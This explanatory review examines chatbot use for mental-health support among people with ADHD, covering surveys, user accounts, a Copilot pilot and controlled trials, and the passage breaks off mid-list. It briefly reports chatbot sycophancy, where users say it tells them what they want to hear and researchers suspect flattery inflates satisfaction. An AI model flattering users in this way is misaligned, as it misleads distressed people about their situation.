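# Chatbots as mental-health support for people with ADHD and other conditions: reported benefits, risks and how to assess them group by group

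## Who uses chatbots for mental health, and how many have ADHD or another condition?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language by text or voice. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn language patterns from very large amounts of text and generate a new reply each time. Their makers built them for general use, such as drafting emails or explaining tax forms, and not as a health treatment, but people also use them for help with panic attacks, break-ups and sleepless nights.

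Purpose-built chatbots offer psychological support through self-help exercises, education about a condition and daily symptom checks. Early ones such as Woebot and Wysa mostly followed prewritten decision trees. Therabot, from Dartmouth College, is generative, meaning a language model composes its replies. Its training drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and action.

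Most people who talk to chatbots about their emotions use general-purpose ones. Among young people who look to AI for support, 69% use all-purpose tools, according to a survey by the research group Surgo, covered in MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026). For *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 349 Belgians who had used a chatbot this way, and 70 of the 73 students and 239 of the 276 members of the public chose ChatGPT. Among the students, 63% cited its constant availability, 47% found it easier to talk to than a real person, and 29% said they used chatbots for everything, including this. A student who already has ChatGPT open for an essay can turn to it for support without first deciding to seek help. In its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*, the American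 Psychological Association (2025) also cites a shortage of therapists and the many patients whose insurance doesn't cover one or who have no insurance.

Mental-health conversations make up a small share of chatbot use. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers classed 2.9% of 4.5 million Claude conversations as affective, a category that included counselling, companionship and coaching. A separate analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, cited by Bernaerts and colleagues, put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9%. The share of people who use chatbots this way can be higher than the share of conversations. Someone who asks about homework 99 times and about a panic attack once would count as a user in a survey, though only 1% of their conversations were about mental health.

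### Some vocabulary

Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a condition of persistent inattention, impulsivity or restlessness that impairs daily life. Much of the impairment affects executive function, the mental abilities people use to start, order, remember and finish tasks. For example, a person may know the rent is due and have the money, yet still not pay it. "Neurodivergent" describes anyone whose mind works differently from most people's, as in ADHD, autism or dyslexia. Many people apply the word to themselves without a diagnosis, so counts of neurodivergent people and of diagnoses will not match. "Masking" means hiding neurodivergent traits to pass as typical, which is often exhausting and distressing.

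Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, even when this makes its answers less accurate. "It just tells me what I want to hear," one young user told Surgo.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to a treatment or a comparison group. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference probably comes from the treatment. Researchers often express this difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. If people with an app end up 5 points lower on a depression scale than the comparison group, and scores typically spread by 10 points, d is 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

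### How common is it?

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, conducted in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% said they had ever sought mental health advice from a chatbot when they felt "sad, angry, nervous, or stressed", which scales up to about 8.2 million people. The share was 24.1% among 18 to 21 year olds. Of those who had sought advice this way, 43% did so at least monthly, and 63% had told nobody about it.

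An earlier RAND survey found 13.1%, so use seems to have grown by almost half in about a year. Some of that growth may come from a difference in wording. The earlier question, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among Adolescents* (2025), covered feeling sad, angry or nervous but didn't include the word "stressed", and stress before an exam is a lower bar than sadness.

Estimates from other surveys vary widely around RAND's. In a Rutgers survey of 1,500 US adults aged 18 to 24, published in *JAMA Network Open*, 34% had ever used a chatbot for mental health support and 27% had done so in the past month, according to Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026). But in a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll, only 20% of US adults under 30 said they ever use chatbots "for emotional support or advice". The share was 13% at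 ages 30 to 49, 4% at 50 to 64 and 2% at 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues asked 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 on how many days in a typical week they used generative AI "to discuss or deal with your mental health concerns", and 35% named at least one day. That is higher than Pew's figure for people who had ever done so, so the two results cannot both describe the same population. The most likely reason is the sample. Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial panel of people who take online surveys for payment, and they warn against reading their percentages as national estimates. Seven in ten respondents had seen a mental health professional at some point, which suggests the group was unusually familiar with mental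 health. The invitation did not mention AI, which is a strength of the study.

A 2026 study by the psychologist Dorit Hadar Shoval found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help (Gawel 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*). Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a preprint that appears to describe the same study, gives 29.3% of 584 users. The share of all adults would be lower, because these figures leave out people who don't use generative AI.

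Estimates differ most in England. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports that 662 of 24,132 pupils (2.7%) in a school survey from February to May 2025 had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* puts the figure at one in four among nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. Age explains a little of the difference, since over half the school sample was 11 to 14. Okechukwu and colleagues suspect that the way their question was framed also contributed. Most researchers ask what people use AI for and offer mental health as one of the uses. The school questionnaire instead asked where pupils had found mental health support and listed AI among options ranging from websites to specialist services. A pupil who had complained to ChatGPT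 about a friend might well not think of that as accessing support.

A British survey shows the same pattern within a single sample. The London hospital charity CW+ and the polling company Survation questioned 2,002 people aged 11 to 25 in February and March 2026, and CW+'s *Best For You Digital Research Narrative Report* gives the results. When asked where they had sought help for their difficulties, 5% mentioned any digital resource. When asked directly about AI, three in five said they had used it for help with their mental health, which included looking up information.

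Estimates of how many AI users turn to chatbots for mental health run from 3% to 70%. Bodner and colleagues combined 19 surveys from 2024 to 2026 and arrived at roughly 27%. The average was 19% across the five surveys that verified respondents were real people, and 35.8% across the other fourteen. Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that bots may fill in 30% to 50% of responses to unverified online surveys. One small study of 107 community members, which found 47%, raises the verified average considerably. The other four verified surveys range from 5% to 16% and average 12%.

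The headline figure of "one in three" is somewhat doubtful. For American adults as a whole, a verified and weighted poll by the health-policy organisation KFF in early 2026 put the share at 16%, and Pew's figures by age suggest a similar or lower share. A fifth to a third is believable for people in their late teens and early twenties. For Britain, the range is still too wide to pick a number. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* relies on a survey in which the figure was 37% of 2,000 adults. Bodner and colleagues could not establish what checks that survey made on respondents' identities.

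### Counting people with a diagnosis

Almost none of these surveys can show how many users have ADHD or any other named condition. McBain and colleagues did not ask about diagnoses; they asked about feelings in words a 12-year-old would understand. Ueda and colleagues used a four-question screen for symptoms of depression and anxiety, and a third of their sample scored as moderate to severe, but the screen does not establish a diagnosis or cover attention. Bodner and colleagues report that data are notably lacking on people with diagnosed mental illness and on older adults.

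The closest thing to an exception is a 2025 survey by Rousmaniere and colleagues of 499 US adults with a mental health condition. About 49% used language models for support, although Bodner and colleagues report this as a share of those who used such models at all, and Bernaerts and colleagues report it as a share of all participants. Either way, the survey measures the proportion of people with a condition who use chatbots, so it can't show what proportion of chatbot users have a condition.

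Two British surveys come close to answering this question for ADHD and autism, but neither does. Okechukwu and colleagues included self-identified neurodivergence, but not special educational needs, among the ten traits in their statistical model. They report higher use among trans and gender-diverse pupils, ethnic minorities, pupils whose families had run short of food, and those with more depression and anxiety, loneliness or a history of self-harm. They do not list neurodivergence as a significant association, but neurodivergent pupils may still use chatbots more than their classmates do. The model compares pupils who are equally anxious, lonely and so on. If neurodivergent pupils are more anxious to begin with, the estimate for neurodivergence leaves out any extra use that results from the anxiety.

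The label "neurodivergent" is also broad. In the survey's 2023 round, it covered pupils who said they were dyslexic, dyspraxic or autistic, or had ADHD (Skripkauskaite, Geulayov and colleagues, 2026, *Patterns of help-seeking for mental health problems in 1001 self-identified neurodivergent adolescents*). A dyslexic pupil and one with ADHD could have different reasons for talking to a chatbot, and a pooled figure would hide any such difference.

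CW+ did record ADHD (277 respondents) and autism (163) separately. Both groups reported far more distress than the sample as a whole:

| Reported by respondents | ADHD | Autistic | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, past 12 months | 77% | 80% | 50% |
| Depression, past 12 months | 57% | 64% | 33% |
| Self-harm | 28% | 31% | 14% |
| Hard to say they need support | 54% | 54% | 37% |
| Do not know how to get support | 48% | 47% | 31% |
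| Doubt that digital support would work | 40% | 45% | 30% |

CW+ does not report AI use by condition, though its data should allow it, since 277 people are enough to estimate a percentage to within about six points either way. The result is hard to predict. Someone who finds it hard to ask a stranger for help has a reason to prefer a chatbot, but young people with ADHD were also more doubtful that digital support works, and CW+ found that endorsements from the NHS and similar assurances did less to win them over to AI. Surveys of the general population may include too few people with a given condition for this kind of breakdown. McBain and colleagues' main analysis had 184 users, and if one in ten of them had ADHD, that would leave only 18, so small groups need their own methods.

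### Why more symptoms among users is not evidence of harm

In the studies that measured symptoms, chatbot users had more of them. In Ueda and colleagues' sample, people who screened positive for depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of weekly use, after adjustment for age, income and other traits. The Rutgers team found more depression and anxiety among people who had used a chatbot in the past month. Among English pupils, each standard-deviation increase on a depression and anxiety scale was associated with 1.46 times the odds of use.

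Each of these surveys measured people at a single point in time, so the results can't show whether chatbots make people anxious. They fit at least as well with anxious people turning to ChatGPT for help, or with loneliness or poverty leading to both anxiety and chatbot use. The questions also affect who counts as a user. Someone who never feels sad, angry, nervous or stressed has no reason to ask for advice about it, and so can't be in RAND's group of users. People who see therapists have more symptoms than people who don't for the same reason. *New Horizons in Higher Education*, a study of 298 health-sciences students in the United Arab Emirates, also found a link between chatbot use and depression and anxiety, which it attributes to help-seeking rather than causation.

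It is less clear whether chatbot users also get human help. In the RAND study, users were more likely than other young people to have talked to a physician about their mental health (adjusted odds ratio 1.89), but in the Rutgers study, users were no more likely than non-users to seek professional care. In the English schools, 46% of users had been to formal services in the past year.

These findings don't show that chatbots are harmless. Distress can lead a person to use a chatbot that then makes the distress worse, and a single survey can't show whether this happened. Users' satisfaction doesn't rule out harm either. In RAND's survey, 92% of users called the advice at least somewhat helpful, but McBain and colleagues caution that this may reflect flattery rather than good advice. People also tend to ask for advice on their worst days, which often pass anyway. Distinguishing these explanations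 requires measuring the same people repeatedly or, better, running a randomised trial.

This caution applies especially to ADHD, given the barriers shown in CW+'s figures. A 19-year-old with ADHD might talk to ChatGPT because she does not know which service to call and cannot bring herself to tell a stranger. The next survey would count her as a distressed user regardless of how the chatbot affected her.

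## What do people with ADHD say chatbots do for them?

People with ADHD mostly describe practical help from chatbots, such as starting a task they dread, getting the gist of a long document or working out what to do first. Fewer describe emotional support. These accounts come from interviews, design workshops and Reddit posts, because the large surveys rarely record diagnoses.

An early account is *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* by Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025). They searched 61 Reddit communities for entries from November 2022 to January 2024 that mentioned AI, ChatGPT or similar terms. They kept the 27 communities for autism, ADHD, social anxiety and dyslexia, the only conditions with enough material. Three researchers labelled 1,653 posts, comments and replies by subject. The table shows, for each group of communities, the share of labelled entries that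 described each kind of use.

| Use described | ADHD | Autism | Social anxiety | Dyslexia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and work | 26.3% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| Learning | 11.7% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Emotional well-being | 7.3% | 28.3% | 34.0% | under 0.1% |
| Communicating with people | 6.7% | 34.7% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mental health support | 3.3% | 8.0% | 12.0% | under 0.1% |

In the ADHD communities, productivity came up more than twice as often as any other use. In the autism and social anxiety communities, people wrote mostly about conversation and feelings. The figures are counts of entries, not people, so frequent posters have more influence on them, and people who tried ChatGPT once and were indifferent to it probably never posted.

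### Starting a task

For *Scaffolding Metacognition with GenAI*, Zhu, Yu and Luo (2026) held individual design sessions of 70 to 100 minutes with 20 Chinese university students with medical evidence of an ADHD diagnosis. The students were aged 19 to 24, and most lived in mainland China. Each described their difficulties with academic work and then sketched an AI tool that might help. Five ADHD coaches and intervention specialists later commented on the sketches.

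Six of the students said they felt overwhelmed when they had many tasks, and four said they lacked the motivation to act on their intentions. One said perfectionism made it harder to begin.

A specialist said that students with ADHD often set goals like "lose 20 pounds" when they need something like "do 10 jumping jacks on the balcony".

Chatbots can break big jobs into small steps. One member of an ADHD community wrote on Reddit that working in small steps had always helped, but that working out the steps took a long time, and a chatbot now did this for them. People with ADHD may value this help more than others do because planning draws on executive function, so following the usual advice to "make a plan" means starting with what they find hardest.

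In *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots* (2026), Giri, Brady and Marathe heard much the same in 23 interviews with neurodivergent adults, most of whom had ADHD or were autistic. Interviewees asked chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, to split overwhelming tasks into steps, from an evening routine to building a website, and said this reduced procrastination.

### A worked example

Suppose a man with ADHD has owed his employer an expenses claim for two months. "Do expenses" looks like one job on his to-do list, but it involves several. He has to find the receipts, some in a coat and some in his email, find the form, and remember what each trip was for. He can't see which comes first, so he turns to something else.

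He borrows an idea from a prompt that Carik and colleagues found in an ADHD community. In the original, ChatGPT acts as a personal ADHD coach that asks for the day's tasks and orders them by time limit and difficulty, with the easiest first to build momentum. His version reads: "Act as my ADHD coach. I've avoided my expenses for two months. The receipts are in my coat, my bag and my email. Ask me one question if you need to, then give me only the first step. It should take two minutes."

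A useful reply would ask when the claim is due. Once he has answered, it would give him one instruction: put the coat and bag on the table and take out every receipt, without sorting them. When he types that he has finished, the next replies might run like this:

1. Photograph the pile.
2. Search your inbox for "receipt" and the name of the train company.
3. Open the form and fill in only the dates.

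A twelve-point plan for getting his finances in order would be less useful. He would have to read it, remember it and choose where to begin, which is the problem he started with. Some Reddit users with ADHD complained that answers suited neurotypical people and needed many rounds of correction. About half of the complaints in the ADHD communities were about how hard it was to write prompts that worked.

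Even the good reply leaves him a lot to do alone. He has to remember that the chatbot might help, open it, and supply the facts, because it does not know about the coat. He has to check its advice against his employer's rules, since a chatbot that has never seen the expenses policy can still confidently give a figure for the smallest claim that needs a receipt. Then he has to stand up, and afterwards return to the conversation instead of reading the news on the same phone. In *The Typing Cure* (2024), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, an interviewee named Walter complained: "There's really no mechanism to translate the advice it gives me into action."

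### Help with starting, less help with finishing

*Extending LLM-based support for software engineers with ADHD* (Shah, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build that missing mechanism, a desktop program called Tether 2.0 that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Its planning mode asks the engineer about a project and turns the answers into a checklist with time limits. Other modes help with writing, debugging and reviewing code. The program also tracks which window is open and how long the computer has been idle, so it can send a nudge or recap the work after an interruption.

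Shah and colleagues wanted to survey software engineers with ADHD but found them hard to recruit, so they showed a recorded demonstration of the tool to 16 people with expertise in software, psychology or design, two of whom disclosed ADHD. On a scale from 1 to 5, these experts gave the tool an average of 4.00 for breaking down tasks, 3.81 for starting them, and 3.31 each for sustaining focus and finishing. They rated the risk that the tool would become a distraction at 3.19 and the likelihood that engineers would adopt it at 3.13.

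The gap between starting and finishing is less than one point per rater, and the raters were judging a video, so it is only weak evidence. It fits the expenses example, where the chatbot helped most at the beginning.

One software engineer with ADHD used Tether 2.0 for about two weeks and was more positive about it than the experts. He liked the planner best, said the notifications got him back to work when he drifted, and thought the tool helped him finish tasks as well as start them. Two weeks may be too short to tell whether these benefits last. Eight students in Zhu and colleagues' study had used alarm apps such as Pomodoro timers, which divide work into short timed blocks. The apps helped at first, but then the students got used to the alerts or began to ignore them.

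### Holding information in mind

Many people with ADHD have trouble with working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. They often report using chatbots to reduce how much they have to remember at once. One Reddit user had ChatGPT summarise long documents because they lost attention and could not pick out the main ideas. Another used a chatbot to generate practice tests from lecture slides and notes, because organising the material used up the energy they needed to study it. Giri and colleagues' interviewees, especially those with ADHD or dyslexia, valued summaries of long texts and lectures. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reviews a survey in which students with disabilities commonly used ChatGPT when they struggled to sustain attention or organise their thoughts.

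*It's Like Drinking from a Fire Hose* (2026), a study of how people with ADHD learn from videos, includes five participants who used AI to turn material into summaries, highlights or notes. Nine participants, including three of those five, were hesitant about using AI because they doubted the accuracy or authenticity of its output. Checking a summary means comparing it with the long original, which takes the kind of sustained attention the summary was supposed to save.

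How much an error in a chatbot's summary matters depends on the stakes. If a summary of a colleague's emails leaves something out, the colleague will probably mention it again, but a student who revises from a faulty summary may not find out until the exam.

### The Copilot evaluation

The most cited figure on neurodivergent users comes from *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the British government's Department for Business and Trade. It covers a three-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The department gave out 1,000 licences in late 2024 and asked holders to keep a diary for a week. It analysed 300 diaries, a response rate of 32%, and 82% of those came from people who had volunteered for the trial. The department concluded that Copilot was "particularly beneficial for neurodiverse colleagues", who were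 significantly more satisfied than other users.

The department does not say how many neurodivergent people that finding rests on, how many of them had ADHD, or how much more satisfied the group was. Carik and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 to 20% of the world's population is neurodivergent. If the same were true of the diary keepers, 45 to 60 of them would have been neurodivergent, and fewer would have given usable answers, because about a fifth of all respondents skipped the satisfaction question. The true number could be well below that.

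The statistical evidence is also weak. The p-value for satisfaction was 0.0998, meaning that if neurodivergent staff were no more satisfied than others, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The department counted anything below 0.1 as significant, whereas researchers usually require a value below 0.05. The result for willingness to recommend Copilot was stronger, at 0.035. But the department compared seven groups with a health condition or disability on both measures, and one or two of those fourteen tests would be expected to fall below 0.1 by chance. Three did, two for neurodivergent staff and one for staff with any condition, which includes neurodivergent staff.

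Several results support the finding. Volunteers were no more satisfied than staff given a licence at random, so enthusiasm for AI may not explain the high ratings. The department interviewed two people who reported a neurodivergent condition, and a user with ADHD said Copilot had "levelled the playing field". Staff with a disability found it harder than others to readjust when the licences ended.

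People can be satisfied with Copilot without doing better work. The department timed a few people on set tasks, and Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, compared with almost 42 for non-users. Only five people did that task, and the department excluded those who reported a health condition that affected their work. The timings therefore can't show whether Copilot helps people with ADHD more than it helps their colleagues without ADHD.

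### Time and priorities

Six of the students in Zhu and colleagues' study had trouble estimating how long a task would take, and three struggled to set priorities. One of them would spend her time on designs she enjoyed and never start the programming she had to do. The coaches and specialists recognised the pattern, describing students who write enormous to-do lists and overestimate how much they will finish.

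The students sketched tools that would pull tasks out of scattered emails and chat messages, estimate durations and adjust the plan when the day went wrong. These ideas show what students want, which may differ from what ChatGPT already does for them. A Reddit user with ADHD wished for something similar, an AI "executive coach" that would announce the day's goals, remind the user to take breaks and say when to switch tasks. A person who loses track of time can't be relied on to open a chatbot at the right moment, so the user wanted a tool that starts the conversation.

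There is little evidence that current tools help people manage their time. In the Copilot trial, scheduling was among the least popular uses. Staff recorded 14 attempts and were dissatisfied with five of them. After the department adjusted for unused results and for work that people did only because they had Copilot, scheduling took over half an hour longer per task than it would have without the tool. Those figures cover all staff, not just those with ADHD, and arranging a meeting is different from deciding what to do first. Ordering a list that the user has already typed out, as in the ADHD coach prompt, is an easier request.

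### Upsetting messages and rejection

Some of the people Giri and colleagues interviewed had a chatbot summarise emotionally charged messages so that they could deal with the content without being overwhelmed by the tone. For example, a chatbot might reduce a manager's irritated email about a late report to requests to send the draft by Thursday and copy in the finance team. The reader can act on those before facing the original. But the tone can be part of the message. If the manager is close to issuing a formal warning, a calm summary could hide the most important thing in the email.

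People with ADHD also describe turning to chatbots after feeling rejected. Many use the term "rejection-sensitive dysphoria" for sudden, intense distress at real or perceived criticism, though it is not an official diagnosis. One Reddit user said ChatGPT helped with this and felt like a safe place to vent. Another used it to work through a short exercise they had learned in cognitive behavioural therapy when they were overwhelmed by anxiety and their therapist was unavailable.

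Getting work done can also depend on regulating emotions. A student in Zhu and colleagues' sessions kept delaying a thesis draft for fear of disappointing an adviser. Talking about that fear might ease it in a way that a list of small steps wouldn't.

These accounts are fewer than those about tasks. In the ADHD communities, fewer than 20 entries were about emotional regulation, which was half of the entries on emotional well-being. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (Aghakhani and Rezapour, 2026) analysed a larger set of 5,126 Reddit posts about using AI for therapy or emotional support, drawn from 47 mental health communities. More than 900 came from the ADHD and autism communities. Across all the communities, people were most positive when the AI helped with particular activities, such as reflection or coping exercises, and with their own goals. Feeling emotionally close to it was only weakly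 linked to a positive view.

One person's needs can differ by condition. An interviewee in *The Typing Cure* found a chatbot useful for ADHD-related challenges but ineffective for the dysregulation she associated with autism.

Eight of Giri and colleagues' 23 interviewees used a chatbot in place of another person, in some cases to avoid burdening friends. That may be a relief, but it can also mean that friends don't find out when the person is struggling. Other concerns about relying on chatbots this way include compulsive use, lost skills and privacy.

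### Who the studies leave out

Chinese undergraduates, American interviewees, anonymous Reddit users and a few British civil servants all describe trouble with starting, remembering or organising, and value tools that do some of this for them. Their accounts are good evidence of what people want and why, but none of these studies used a comparison group to test whether the tools helped people pay more bills on time or feel better a month later.

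Most of the participants were also people who already liked the technology, or at least hadn't given up on it:

- Zhu and colleagues admitted only students who were interested in using technology to manage their work, and 19 of the 20 had already used generative AI.
- Giri and colleagues interviewed no one who avoided chatbots, and their participants were mostly young and comfortable with technology.
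- Glazko, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Autoethnographic Insights from Neurodivergent GAI "Power Users"*, studied particularly committed users, as the title suggests.

Suppose 100 people with ADHD try ChatGPT for planning and 70 give up within a month. A researcher who interviews 20 of the remaining 30 could collect 20 favourable accounts of a tool that most people had abandoned. By contrast, the video-learning study was about videos, not AI, and its participants who were hesitant about using AI outnumbered those who used it.

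A reported benefit may also have little to do with ADHD, because some participants had other conditions. Eight of Zhu and colleagues' 20 students listed another condition, including depression, bipolar disorder and autism. In *Rethinking Productivity with GenAI*, Jamshed, Naseem and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 neurodivergent students about their academic work, including some with ADHD, autism and OCD.

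People can also misremember how they use a chatbot, particularly if they have memory difficulties. *Applying Stimulated Recall Interviewing* (2026) proposes a method that could help with this in engineering students who have ADHD. In stimulated recall, a researcher shows people a record of what they did, such as a screen recording, and asks what they were thinking at each point. A student who remembers ChatGPT "helping with the essay" might see from the recording that she spent forty minutes rewording prompts.

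*Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) reports that research on how adults with ADHD use ChatGPT is only just emerging, and that there are no established educational tools for ADHD built on it.

### Adapting the person or the workplace

Some of the difficulties in these accounts come from the setting as well as from ADHD. Shah and colleagues note that live meetings, frequent interruptions and constant task-switching make work harder for software engineers with ADHD. Formal adjustments exist, but people underuse them because of stigma, unclear procedures or not knowing about them. A chatbot lets an employee cope without asking for adjustments, so the employer has no reason to learn that the work is badly arranged.

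The British Copilot trial shows how this can happen. *Flying with Co-Pilot* (2025), a Department for Business and Trade blog post about neurodivergent staff, praises Copilot for drawing the key points out of long, laborious email chains that seem central to how the department communicates. Shorter emails would help everyone in the same way, without a licence. Giri and colleagues ask a related question about masking, which is whether tools should help people hide their traits or help create settings where they don't need to. *Neurodivergence and GenAI part 1* (2025), a post on a University of Technology Sydney teaching blog, asks whether self-guided AI support supplements existing support, replaces it or exposes its failures.

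Carik and colleagues found that people with ADHD swap prompts and workarounds in their communities, and they cite the argument that having to devise such fixes themselves puts an extra burden on people who are already marginalised. Some students also can't afford subscriptions.

Users would probably reply that they have a deadline on Friday and can't redesign the office by then. That is a fair point, and using a chatbot doesn't stop anyone from also asking for a quieter room. None of these studies tested whether it makes people less likely to ask, or employers less likely to agree. Shah and colleagues' experts doubted that software could make up for a bad environment. One thought Tether 2.0 would work best for remote workers, and another warned that it might make it even harder to stay focused where interruptions are excessive.

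## Have controlled trials confirmed any benefit, and in whom?

Randomised trials have confirmed some benefit, but mostly from programs that differ from the chatbots people use. In the largest ADHD trial, a scripted online program reduced adults' symptoms. Generative chatbots have reduced depression in several trials, but the evidence for anxiety is weaker. No published trial appears to have tested whether a generative chatbot such as ChatGPT reduces ADHD symptoms in adults.

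### Small trials of scripted chatbots for ADHD

Selaskowski, Reiland and colleagues at University Hospital Bonn randomly assigned 40 adults with ADHD to use either a chatbot or an ordinary app for three weeks (*Chatbot-supported psychoeducation in adult attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder*, 2023). Both provided psychoeducation, teaching people about their condition and how to manage it, with the same material on subjects such as self-organisation, stress and impulsive behaviour. The app presented each topic in a fixed order. The chatbot asked what the user wanted to know, and the user mostly answered by tapping one of several ready-made replies. The researchers expected the chatbot to work better because it gave people more choice.

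Among the 34 people who finished, clinician-rated symptoms fell by 21% with the chatbot and 24% with the app. Self-rated symptoms fell by 13% and 16%, respectively. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Depression, anxiety, stress and quality of life did not improve in either group.

The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show that either program caused the improvement. It also can't show that the two programs work equally well. Atzor, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Therapie-Apps und digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen in der Behandlung der adulten Aufmerksamkeitsdefizit‑/Hyperaktivitätsstörung*, a German review that shares several authors with the trial, note that the trial was not designed to establish that the chatbot was no worse than the app. With 17 people per group, it could easily have missed a modest difference. A technical fault also gave 14 of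 the 17 chatbot users only partial access to one of the eight modules.

An earlier Korean trial had a more encouraging result. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Mobile app-based chatbot to deliver cognitive behavioral therapy*, gave 23 people a chatbot called Todaki and another 23 a book on managing attention problems. After four weeks, total ADHD symptoms had fallen significantly only in the chatbot group. On average, people opened Todaki about 20 times and used it for an hour and a quarter in total. They liked its friendly, empathic character best and its unnatural conversation least.

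In this pilot study, participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Selaskowski and colleagues note that Jang's team recruited people with attention deficits regardless of diagnosis, so the participants may not have had ADHD. They also note that among those who followed the instructions, the improvement was mainly in impulsivity, with none in inattention.

### A larger trial of a scripted program

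The best evidence for a digital treatment in adult ADHD comes from a trial of attexis, a German online program based on cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. It works somewhat like a chatbot, in that the user reads a short passage and picks a reply from a list, which determines the next passage. It might offer to repeat a topic or suggest an unexpected exercise to someone whose attention is drifting. But people wrote all of its text in advance, and the main topics come in a fixed order.

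D'Amelio, Betz and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of attexis, a digital intervention based on cognitive behavioral therapy*, randomly assigned 337 adults whose ADHD was confirmed by a structured interview to usual care alone or usual care plus attexis. Usual care could be medication, psychotherapy or no treatment. After three months, the attexis group scored 5 points lower on an 18-question scale of ADHD symptoms, an effect size of 0.85. After six months, the effect size was 0.61.

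Most attexis users did not improve dramatically, although an effect size of 0.85 counts as large. The researchers defined a responder as someone whose score fell by at least 30%. In the attexis group, 11.6% responded, compared with 1.2% of the others, or about one extra person in ten. Someone who starts at 50 on the scale, which has a maximum of 72, has to drop 15 points to qualify, three times the average advantage over the comparison group. The effect size looks large because scores varied little between people once the researchers had adjusted for where each person started.

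Attexis also seems to have helped with daily life. 26% of the attexis group made a meaningful gain in work and social functioning, compared with 12% of the comparison group. Of the results in these trials, this is the closest to the practical help that people with ADHD describe getting from chatbots. Symptoms got worse in 11% of the attexis group and 24% of the comparison group.

One reason for caution is that participants rated themselves and knew whether they had the program. Those who spent more hours in it did not improve more, which is odd if the exercises caused the improvement, though some people may stop once they have what they need. Users rated their likelihood of recommending attexis at 6.1 out of 10 on average. Some of the authors work for Gaia, the company behind attexis.

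Other digital programs have done less well. In a trial of NeuroNation MED, an app with exercises meant to strengthen memory and attention, adults with ADHD showed no significant improvement in sustained attention, verbal memory or mental flexibility after 12 weeks (reviewed in Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis, 2026, *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*). Attexis may have done better because it teaches ways of coping with poor attention, while NeuroNation MED tries to train attention itself.

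### Has anyone tested a generative chatbot for ADHD?

Controlled trials have confirmed some benefit in children. Mitsea and colleagues searched for randomised trials of AI programs published in English up to June 2026, and ADHD was the most common condition in the 24 they included. In one trial, kindergarten children with ADHD who shared books with a chatbot built on GPT-4 gained more vocabulary and learned to read more characters than children who read with a parent. This result is little guide to whether ChatGPT can help an adult with tasks such as filing a tax return.

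For chatbots in adults with ADHD, the review relies on the Bonn and Korean trials, and it overstates what both showed. It credits the Bonn chatbot with improving planning and organisation, which that trial did not measure, and describes the Korean participants as adults with ADHD. It also counts the Bonn chatbot as artificial intelligence, although Atzor and colleagues say it uses no generative AI and follows set conversation paths. A reader who saw only the review's conclusion, that AI can effectively assist conventional treatment, could easily assume that a system like ChatGPT had been tested in these adults.

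A title can also suggest more evidence than the paper provides. *The Impact of Using ChatGPT on Improving Focus in Students* (Medghalchi, Hassanzadeh Rad and Zavar Mousavi, 2025) describes one veterinary student with ADHD who found it easier to concentrate on preparing for an English exam with ChatGPT. The account is useful, but it has no comparison group. *An Evidence-Based AI Virtual Assistant for Young People* (Bryant, Hallett and colleagues, 2026) reports only the design and a prototype of a generative assistant that a British team is building for young people with ADHD.

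### Generative chatbots for other conditions

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, a program from Dartmouth. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave half of them Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waitlist. They measured symptoms after four and eight weeks. The effect sizes were about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder concerns.

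By the eighth week, depression scores had fallen by about 8 points on average in the Therabot group and by about 4 points among people on the waiting list. If the researchers had measured only Therabot users, as many app companies do, they would have credited the chatbot with about twice the benefit.

A newer trial included ChatGPT itself. For Kuta (2026), *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, 147 adults from English-speaking countries spent three weeks in one of three groups:

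- 44 used ChatMind, a generative chatbot set up to deliver solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards a goal.
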